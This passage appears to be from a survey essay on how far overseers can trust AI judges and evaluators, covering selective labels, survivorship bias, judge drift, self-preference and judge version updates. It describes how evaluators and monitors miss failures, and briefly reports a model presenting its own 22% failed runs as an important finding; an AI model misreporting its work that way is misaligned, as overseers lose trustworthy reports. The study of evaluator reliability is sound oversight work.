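Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used bail decisions to describe the general problem. A court finds out whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if it releases that defendant. Released defendants are not a random sample, so their outcomes are a poor guide to how accurate a computer's predictions would have been for the defendants the court jailed. An evaluator that blocks an AI agent's actions creates a similar problem, since nobody sees what a blocked action would have done.

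Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. A lenient court releases people whom a strict one would have jailed, so their behaviour can be observed. But this doesn't work for defendants whom every court would jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines a related limitation. Similarly, an overseer can run an evaluator at a more sensitive setting and check the extra flags, but that won't reveal a kind of failure that no setting flags.

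Medical testing has a similar problem, called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

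We can correct this by assuming that the biopsied patients in each group are typical of that group. The abnormal scans then include about 67 cancers (50/75 × 100) and the normal scans about 50 (5/40 × 400), so the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found this kind of bias in 54%.

A random audit of unflagged cases supplies the missing data, but if the audit is small, one or two cases can change the estimate a lot. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected figure of 100%. A single missed case would have cut it to 70%.

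The evaluator in the table would need a large audit too. If experts checked 300 unflagged outputs at random and found nothing wrong, up to 1% of the unflagged outputs could still be bad by the rule of three, or about 1,000 outputs. The evaluator might then be catching only a third of all bad outputs. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, the experts would have to check about 5,600 unflagged outputs and find none bad.

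Auditors can save work by checking a larger share of the cases where they expect errors, as long as they also sample the rest and weight the results by how common each group is. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial language models, compared two AI judges on 3,000 responses. A researcher who couldn't see the judges' verdicts labelled all 252 responses on which they disagreed and 252 of those on which they agreed. After weighting, the researcher agreed with one judge, a DeepSeek model, 91.4% of the time. The study's figures imply that roughly 60% of that judge's errors were on responses where the other judge made the same mistake, so checking only the disagreements would have missed those errors.

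Uneven checking can mislead even when every case is checked in some way. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive test. For the other 74, researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. An overseer does much the same when they send flagged outputs to experts but count unflagged ones as good unless a user complains. Both kinds of error then look rarer than they are.

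### Failures that checkers miss or misclassify

Checking a case adds evidence only if the checkers can recognise a mistake. Suppose they notice a share d of the evaluator's mistakes. If they notice none in n cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of noticeable mistakes, and so 3/(n × d) on the true error rate. With 300 cases and checkers who notice half the mistakes, the bound on the true error rate is 2% instead of 1%. If d is unknown, the record sets no upper bound on that rate.

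One way to estimate d is to plant known mistakes and count how many the checkers find. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) used a similar method on the automated scorers that supply ground truth for tests of AI agents. The researchers put seven kinds of fault into three scorers, one at a time, and their eight checks detected every kind in all three. Real faults may be harder to find than the ones researchers think of planting.

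A record can also leave out what kind of failure occurred. When a monitor decides whether a driverless car should brake, a false alarm makes the car brake for no reason and a miss lets it drive into danger, but a log may show only that the monitor failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how this missing detail affects the confidence an assessor can claim, again using the least favourable prior.

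Leaving the kind of failure out of the record makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can matter enormously after one failure. In the paper's example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence that its failure rate is below a strict limit, and then fails once. An assessor who knows only that it failed needs to see about 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who knows which kind of failure it was needs to see about 10 trillion.

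The extra detail makes the assessor more cautious because the original confidence was about the total failure rate. A good monitor might have a tiny rate of false alarms and almost never miss a danger. If so, a single miss is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one, and a log that records only "failure" omits that evidence. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors never miss, no number of correct decisions will restore the 95% confidence. For an incomplete log, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split between misses and false alarms, then reporting the lowest.

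Their model assumes that every failure is correctly identified in the log, so it leaves out the added doubt from unnoticed mistakes. A better log would record each input, the verdict and the evaluator's version, so someone could classify the failures later. Some classifications would still be uncertain. If the car brakes and nothing happens, reviewers have to simulate what it would have done otherwise to judge whether braking was necessary.

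### Disputed cases and retired evaluators

People who build test sets often remove cases on which the experts disagree, because a case without a clear right answer can't show whether a judge is right. But disputed cases tend to be hard. If a judge is right on 95% of clear cases and 60% of disputed ones, and a fifth of cases are disputed, removing them raises its score from 88% to 95%. GPT-4's agreement with experts on MT-Bench was likewise much higher when ties were left out.

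Salinas and colleagues took their instructions from a set of 51,734 comparisons between chatbot answers. They dropped ambiguous prompts and kept 6,548, so their agreement rates apply to fairly clear requests.

Another risk of using AI to clean a test set is that it may remove the cases that other AI systems get wrong. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked three language models to look for mislabeled pairs in tests where each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable sentence. When the models chose the better sentence in each English pair, they agreed with the majority of human raters about 94% to 95% of the time, more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the labels that humans rejected, while a single person caught 47%.

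In a preregistered test on ten other language models, Tang and Qu found that removing the pairs their main AI filter flagged raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random left it unchanged. In the French set, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which had labels that humans rejected, and it left 27 bad labels in place. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the filtering mainly distorted their absolute scores. Tang and Qu didn't test AI judges, but a judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the filter would probably also score higher after the filtering.

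Test set builders can reduce these problems by writing the exclusion rules before they run any judge. They can also keep the removed cases and publish the score with and without them. If experts remain divided on a case, recording the share who chose each answer is more informative than leaving the answer blank.

Entire evaluators can disappear from the record too. A company that withdraws each judge that makes a serious mistake can always say that none of its current judges has made one. Missing errors make φ too high when overseers estimate it from past updates. In the earlier example, 4 bad updates out of 40 gave a φ of 0.9. Suppose engineers had also reversed six bad updates within days and kept no record of them. The true share of bad updates would then be 10 of 46, and φ should start at about 0.78.

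*Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1996) corrected for survivorship bias by listing all the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and following every one, including those that later merged into other funds. A company could do the same with AI evaluators by registering each one before its first test and keeping the results of those it rejects or retires.

### Records that a disaster would have ended

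Some failures would destroy the record along with the people who might have read it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that history therefore makes such disasters look too rare. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds where people are still alive to look back, the share with a catastrophe in that period is

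PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their history. The gap grows as Q falls, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half the evidence. A world with frequent deadly eruptions would probably not have lasted, so survival is itself a sign that eruptions are rare. Suppose there were k eruptions in n periods and humanity survived them all. The chance of that history is proportional to

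P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k.

The last factor doesn't contain P, so how deadly eruptions are doesn't affect which value of P fits the history best. That value is k/n, as it would be for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses. With one eruption in 11 periods, a P of 1 in 11 makes the history about 72 times as likely as a P of 0.5 does. Survivors in worlds with P = 0.5 would typically see eruptions in only 1 period in 11, but such worlds have only about one chance in 700 of lasting 11 periods.

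Thomas's argument assumes that people should match their expectations to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers will ever exist. Some philosophers reject this premise. Thomas expects it to be controversial but points out that, without it, ordinary reasoning about coins would depend on whether a toss affects the size of the future population.

Even if Thomas is right, picking out survivors afterwards can still mislead people. In one of Thomas's examples, a man finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found ten such people whether or not it worked. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence.

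An overseer who follows one evaluator from its first day is more like the man who starts with young people. On Thomas's view, each year without a disaster counts in the evaluator's favour, though the rule of three still limits how much the overseer can conclude from a short record. Someone who surveys only the AI companies still in business and finds that none of their evaluators ever missed a catastrophic failure is more like the man who seeks out centenarians. The survey would need a list of deployments made at the start, including those at companies that later closed.

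Smaller failures can provide evidence about larger ones, because people survive the smaller ones and can record them. Ćirković and colleagues suggest estimating the risk of giant asteroid impacts partly from smaller craters and from craters on other bodies in the solar system. For an evaluator, the nearest equivalents are near misses and tests in a sealed environment, where a failure the evaluator misses does no harm and stays in the log.

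## Does a judge that was accurate on older models stay accurate on newer ones?

People can only compare a judge's grades with experts' grades on models that already exist. The judge may soon be grading a newer model whose answers are better and whose mistakes are harder to spot. In the evidence so far, judges often still rank newer models correctly, but they can badly misjudge how good those models are.

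### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with questions whose answers a computer can check. They used DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Nine small models answered each question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, four weak models, mostly older, solved 17% to 26% at the first try, while five strong models, mostly newer, solved 42% to 50%.

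The researchers then showed the judge a right answer and a wrong one from the same model and asked it to pick the right one. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the judge earned credit only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

The judges were built from three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B) using three training recipes. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learns to imitate correct verdicts, which GPT-4o wrote along with their reasoning. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour correct verdicts over incorrect ones. The third recipe combines the two. One version of each judge was trained on weak models' answers and another on strong models' answers. No judge was trained on answers from the model it was built on.

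All nine judges trained on weak answers did 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points worse on strong answers to the mathematics problems. The table averages the study's raw scores on problems the judges had not trained on.

| Judges | Accuracy on weak models' answers | Accuracy on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on weak answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on strong answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

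The drop may have occurred because strong models' mistakes are harder for any judge to recognise, or because the judges learned habits that suit only weak models' answers. The untrained judges had learned from neither set and still lost 3.5 points, about as much as the judges trained on weak answers, which is evidence that difficulty matters.

Comparing two judges on the same strong answers isolates the effect of the training mismatch, because the difficulty is equal for both. Judges trained on strong answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher there than judges that had never trained on anything like them. The average gain was 4.1 points, enough to cancel the whole drop that the other judges showed on strong answers. Judges trained on strong answers also did about a point worse on weak answers, so strong answers weren't simply better training material.

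Supervised fine-tuning on strong answers gained at most two points, while the recipes that included DPO gained at least four. Singh and colleagues also tried updating DPO judges instead of retraining them, by giving judges trained on weak answers one more round of training on strong ones. In raw scores, this gained 3.3 points for the Llama judge and less than one point for the other two, compared with 4.3 to 7.0 points for training afresh on strong answers.

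A company that retrains its judge for newer models can probably still use the retrained judge on older ones. On weak answers, the judges trained on strong answers ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than those trained on weak answers. But a retrained judge is a new evaluator, so it needs its own track record.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where judges trained on weak answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones. Familiarity with how a model writes and reasons may matter more for spotting an error in a long mathematical argument than for checking a multiple-choice answer.

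New questions often reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. Singh and colleagues tested the judges on fresh answers to problems from their training and on problems they had never seen. In mathematics, accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10 points. Untrained judges scored about the same on both sets, so the unseen problems were no harder. A record based on questions from a judge's training data will therefore overstate its accuracy on new questions.

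The experiment only simulates the passage of time. Even its strong models failed at least half of the mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The results therefore don't show how well a judge would find the rare mistakes of a model that almost always succeeds.

### Judges of frontier work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements, to a standard a paying client would accept. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that the developers also built, an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI-made one.

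Researchers tuned the judge on four earlier systems until it accepted about 3% of projects, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then ran it on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8.3% | 18.8% |

At most about a third of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted deserved to be accepted. Its false positive rate, the share of bad projects it accepted, was at least 12% for GPT-5.5, up from at most about 3% for the earlier systems. The original match at 3% was also weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that accepted 3% of projects at random would have matched the total too. A project-by-project comparison would have been a better test.

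In one project, a client asked GPT-5.5 for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive one with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, which an evaluator could notice only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI judges, like the AI workers they grade, can't yet operate professional software reliably. Better-looking work would then fool the judge more often even though the judge had not changed.

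The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The Center for AI Safety considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress, but not for measuring how much work AI can do.

A judge of business advice ranked models even more accurately. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers, and two experts graded each answer from six frontier models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was not one of the six, then graded the same answers. It ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, both on a five-point scale and on a checklist of what a good answer should contain.

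The judge also agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with each other. Measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, its agreement with single experts was 0.47 to 0.51, while agreement between pairs of experts was 0.34 to 0.43. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact of the judge's more extreme scores, but τ depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scale can't raise it. A likelier explanation is that single experts are inconsistent, so a steadier judge matches each of them better than another expert does.

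The judge still overstated the differences between models. It put the best and worst models 1.8 points apart on the five-point scale, while the experts put them 1.1 apart. On the checklist, it gave Claude Fable 5 a lead of 10 percentage points over GPT-5.5, while the experts gave it a lead of 3.5. Someone choosing between those two models would have picked the same one from either set of scores, but might have paid far too much for the better model by relying on the judge's.

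*EuroExec* has no results for older models, so we can't tell from it whether the judge's accuracy has changed. It does show that a judge can rank current models well on difficult, open-ended work, at least when all the evidence is in the text and experts have written a checklist.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

The freelance judge could have agreed with the human evaluators on as many as 88% of GPT-5.5's projects while nearly tripling its success rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain why high agreement allows such large errors. Let a be the share of all outputs that the judge wrongly approves and m the share that it wrongly rejects. Then

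agreement rate r = 1 − a − m, and bias = a − m,

where the bias is the gap between the success rate the judge reports and the true one. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, they cancel out and the bias is zero. If all the mistakes are of one kind, the bias is 1 − r in one direction or the other. A judge with 85% agreement could report a true success rate of 80% as anything from 65% to 95%.

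A comparison between two models can be off by twice as much as a single model's score, because the judge may be too generous to one model and too harsh on the other. If the judge's agreement rate is 85% on each model, it is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true success rates differ by more than 30 points. For two leading models that are two points apart, agreement would have to be above 99%. Real judges usually do better than this worst case, but their agreement rates don't show by how much.

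A judge can reverse the true order of models that are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 80 right, and then uses its own answers to grade other models. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, for a true score of 85, and model B gets the same 80 plus 15 more, for a true score of 95. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from its own, which happens five times for model A and 15 times for model B. It therefore gives model A 95 and model B 85.

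Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that grades yes/no questions by its own answers will rank models in reverse order of accuracy if every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't usually meet that condition, because a newer one usually gets some questions wrong that an older one got right. In a test on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, they graded the ten leading models of mid-2024 using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time. The resulting ranking was very different from the true order, but not a full reversal of it.

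Unlike Llama, the judges of freelance work and business advice didn't have to rely only on their own solutions. The first could compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the second had the experts' checklist. This probably helps explain why they ranked better models correctly.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

A judge's bias may also depend on which model wrote the answer. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from other models. Because of it, a judge with a record of grading other developers' models fairly may still overrate the newest model from its own family.

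*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, had eight models answer the same questions and then rank all eight answers. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Every judge did this, including two Qwen models whose answers came last overall. Neither the quality of the answers, their order on the page, nor explicit knowledge of who wrote each answer explained it. A judge can favour its own answer without recognising it. For example, if it wrongly treats two drugs as safe together, it may recommend them in its answer and then mark that answer as correct.

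In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-preference from ordinary grading mistakes. Judges often vote for their own wrong answers, perhaps because a judge that couldn't answer a question also struggles to grade it. The researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer 35% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

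This correction removed an average of 89.6% of the effect reported in four earlier studies, the share explained by judges' uncertainty about hard questions. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining effect followed an unexpected pattern. The table shows it for six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, on open-ended requests, with sizes in billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

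| Size of judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger judges made fewer mistakes overall, which makes them look fairer in the uncorrected figures, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes favoured themselves. Three other AI models decided by majority vote which answers were worse, so these figures could include some errors. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They similarly found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

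How much judges favour output from models like themselves depends on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them grade the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories written by models that shared their character or model family.

Current frontier models can also overrate their own work. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents doing freelance projects tend to be too optimistic about what they produce, and that results improved when a separate AI critic reviewed each piece. Models' work often has many flaws for a critic to find. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects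 of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot of Epoch's tests that suggests how a model could overrate its own work without favouring itself. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A judge with the same misunderstanding would probably give that report a good grade.

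Overseers can avoid the most direct form of self-preference by choosing a judge from a different developer, as *EuroExec* did, but this doesn't remove mistakes that models from different developers share.

### Correcting a judge with fresh labels

Overseers don't need to know where a judge's bias comes from to correct for it. If experts label a random sample of the new model's outputs, the sample shows how far the judge's average is off. Prediction-powered inference uses this to adjust a much larger number of the judge's verdicts:

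estimate = (average judge score on N unlabelled outputs) + (average of expert score minus judge score on n labelled outputs).

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers from a new model and approves 88% of them. Experts label 200 more answers, chosen at random, and the judge grades those too. The experts approve 156 of the 200 (78%), while the judge approves 174 (87%). The judge's approval rate was nine points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 88 − 9 = 79%.

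The correction removes the bias on average, but it adds little precision. Suppose the judge wrongly approved 24 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected six, so it agreed with the experts on 85% of them. The corrected estimate then has a 95% margin of error of about 5.3 points. The experts' 200 labels alone would have given an estimate of 78%, with a margin of 5.7 points.

A refined version averages the corrected estimate and the experts' own figure, giving the corrected estimate more weight when the judge's verdicts are more informative. Here that weight would be about 62%, and the result would be 78.6% with a margin of error of 4.9 points. Without the judge, the experts would have had to label about 270 answers to get the same margin, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts saved about 70 expert labels.

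More verdicts would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the small labelled sample. Dorner and colleagues show that even with unlimited verdicts, the judge multiplies the value of each expert label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. In the example ρ is about 0.51, so the limit is 1.36. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better if the experts label a random sample and both scores are a simple pass or fail.

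The paper's main theorem covers new models. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the new model's success rate, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the expert labels. This condition roughly describes a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades.

An example with an almost ideal judge shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 tasks, and the judge flags 200 outputs: all 100 failures and 100 good outputs. The judge agrees with the experts 99% of the time, but so would a program that approved everything, because the model succeeds on 99% of the tasks. The judge's flags are much more informative than that program, yet ρ² is only 0.495, and each expert label used with the judge is worth just under two labels used without it.

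If the overseers knew that this judge never missed a failure, they could check only its 200 flags. To know that, they would have to audit a large number of unflagged outputs.

As models improve, their judges have to improve just as fast to stay above the limit. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to seven-eighths. Such a judge is most realistic when checking work is much easier than doing it, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

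Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than the theorem allows. With GPT-4 judging the six models on MT-Bench, the value of a label sometimes nearly doubled but never fully did. On MMLU, with judges that gave simple right-or-wrong verdicts, it more than doubled only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting judges report their confidence helped somewhat. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so the same limit applies when newer judges grade newer models.

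Some methods accept a little bias to get a more accurate estimate from a few labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the labelled sample to set plausible ranges for the judge's true and false positive rates. They then find the failure rate that best fits all the verdicts while keeping both rates within those ranges. In their tests, the version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately had up to 30% less squared error than the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If the ranges are wrong, the estimate will be biased.

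Shen and colleagues set the ranges from labels on the new model's own outputs. Overseers could save effort by using the judge's record on older models instead, but its error rates may be different on the new one. The freelance judge's false positive rate on earlier systems was at most about 3%. If overseers had assumed the same limit for GPT-5.5, they would have concluded from the judge's verdicts that the model succeeded on at least 15% of projects, when the true figure was 6.25%.

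## What happens when the judge itself is updated, and can anyone tell?

A judge's track record belongs to one combination of model, prompt, scoring guide and settings, such as how much randomness the model uses. When developers change one part and keep the judge's name, people may credit the new version with the old one's record.

In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a study presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, three versions of a judge built on ChatGPT graded the same eight stored outputs from Google's Gemini. The average score out of 10 was 0 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens, but an average over all three versions would have been meaningless. The study advises keeping the prompt and judge version fixed and never pooling scores from different versions.

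### Three updates with three different results

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three judges on 348 research proposals. The proposals came from papers submitted to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, so human reviewers had already scored them and identified flaws. The judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. Both versions of each judge received the same prompt, and the researchers preregistered each stage.

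They set aside 48 proposals as anchors: 12 sound ones, 12 flawed ones and 24 chosen without regard to quality. The table shows results on the other proposals. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, and the rank correlation is Kendall's τ.

| Update | Shift in average score | Rank correlation between versions | Share of top 30% replaced | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
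| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

An overseer can't predict which way a judge's scores will move just from knowing that the judge is newer. When updated, Qwen became about 0.3 SD more lenient on both the anchors and the other proposals. Gemma became 0.30 SD stricter on the anchors, but its shift on the other proposals was small enough to be chance. In later tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its cheaper "flash" model.

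The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a much worse problem than you can see from its average. It still wrote different, specific reasons for each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, but its final scores no longer distinguished between them. Someone who checked the judge by reading a sample of its explanations would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

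The failure also depended on the prompt and the task. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the share of anchors with the most common score fell from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the randomness setting. When the same version reviewed code, it gave its most common score in only 31% of cases. A good record on code would not have revealed the failure on proposals.

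The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% should be read with caution. It is close to the roughly 70% expected between two random selections, but the old version also replaced 38% of its own selection when it scored the same proposals again. Zhang and Yang compared the turnover between versions with the average turnover within each version, and found that it was higher by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Mistral's total turnover is about 34% in the figures behind this comparison, well below the 59% in the table. When most proposals tie, the tie-breaking rule can largely decide which ones are selected, so the 93% is better evidence of the failure.

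A new version might also give different scores because it knows more. To test this, the researchers gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical factual notes about each proposal. The notes narrowed the gap between the versions' scores by only 0.06 SD, and irrelevant notes narrowed it by at least as much. The updates seem mostly to have changed how the judges turned what they read into a score, although notes written by experts might have narrowed the gap more.

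### Shifted scale, changed order and lost resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

score = g(w·z + b).

Here z is the judge's assessment of an item on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives each criterion, and b is a constant. The function g converts the total into a mark, with higher totals getting higher marks. An update that changes b shifts the whole scale. One that changes the relative weights can reorder the items, and one that makes g nearly flat gives almost everything the same mark.

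The table shows an invented example of each change with five items and a pass mark of 6.

| Item | Old judge | Shifted scale | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |

With the shifted scale, D now passes, but the ranking is the same. Subtracting a point from every new score or raising the pass mark to 7 would calibrate the new judge. The old judge's record of ranking items would still apply, but its record of pass/fail decisions would apply only after this correction.

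The changed order leaves the average the same, so a dashboard that tracked only the average would miss the change. Yet C has fallen from third place to last, and D has risen from fourth to second. No adjustment that keeps higher scores above lower ones can turn the old ranking into the new one, so the overseers have to either rescore the old items with the new judge or keep using the old judge. Rescoring makes old and new items comparable, but the overseers need ground truth to tell which judge's order is better.

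When the new judge has lost resolution, everything passes. This is the worst of the three failures, even though it raises the average by only 0.2, much less than the shifted scale does. No arithmetic can recover the missing differences, so the overseers should not use the new judge unless they find a prompt that restores them.

Real updates can mix these changes. Zhang and Yang classify Qwen's update mainly as a shifted scale, Gemma's as a changed order and Mistral's as lost resolution. They classify Gemma's this way partly because the new version was stricter on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient on the strongest third. But stretching the scale without changing the order would produce the same pattern. The rank correlations are better evidence that the order changed. The correlation between the two versions was 0.51, compared with at least 0.70 when either version scored the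 proposals twice.

When an update changes a judge's ranking, the new ranking can be better. Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. An overseer who accepted updates only when they reproduced the old judge's ranking would have rejected the judge that agreed most with the human reviewers.

### An audit before the switch

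Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, in which the old and new versions of the judge each score a set of anchors several times. The overseer then asks three questions in order.

1. Does the new judge give more than half the anchors the same score, or barely separate the sound ones from the flawed ones (by less than 0.30 SD)? If so, don't use it.
2. Do the two versions agree with each other on the ranking less than either agrees with itself on a second run? If so, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
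3. Do the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass/fail decisions? If so, calibrate the scores on the anchors.

The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so they tested them on two further updates. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 12.5% of pass/fail decisions about the anchors, and the two DeepSeek models disagreed on 16.7%. All four judges separated sound from flawed proposals well, so the audit recommended calibration both times. The GPT models then scored 220 more proposals and disagreed on 33% of them, which showed that the audit had found a real problem but greatly underestimated its size. Calibration on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%.

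These two tests left out the question about ranking. On the anchors, the rankings from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 correlated at 0.85, while repeated runs of a single version correlated at 0.89 and 0.92. Taken literally, the second question would have led to rescoring instead of calibration. The same is true of the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral updates. A test that leads to rescoring after nearly every update isn't very useful, so the rule should allow for small changes in order.

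Calibration also works less well for individual items than for averages. With 40 anchors, the best methods for predicting the new judge's scores from the old ones reduced the average error for Qwen only from 0.83 to 0.81 points. For Gemma, every method did worse than using the old scores unchanged.

About 24 anchors seem to be enough for a judge that is working normally, if they include known good and bad items. They also have to resemble the work the judge will do, since code anchors would not have revealed Mistral's failure on proposals.

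Five updates are too few to estimate φ well, the probability that an updated judge is no worse than before. But one of the five made a judge nearly useless for its task, so overseers shouldn't assume that φ is close to 1 just because an update comes from the same developer.

### Do updates make judges more accurate?

An update can change a judge's scores without making its verdicts more or less accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. On three sets of paired answers, they measured how often each judge chose the answer people preferred or the one known to be correct. This gave 18 tests of whether the next size or release was more accurate.

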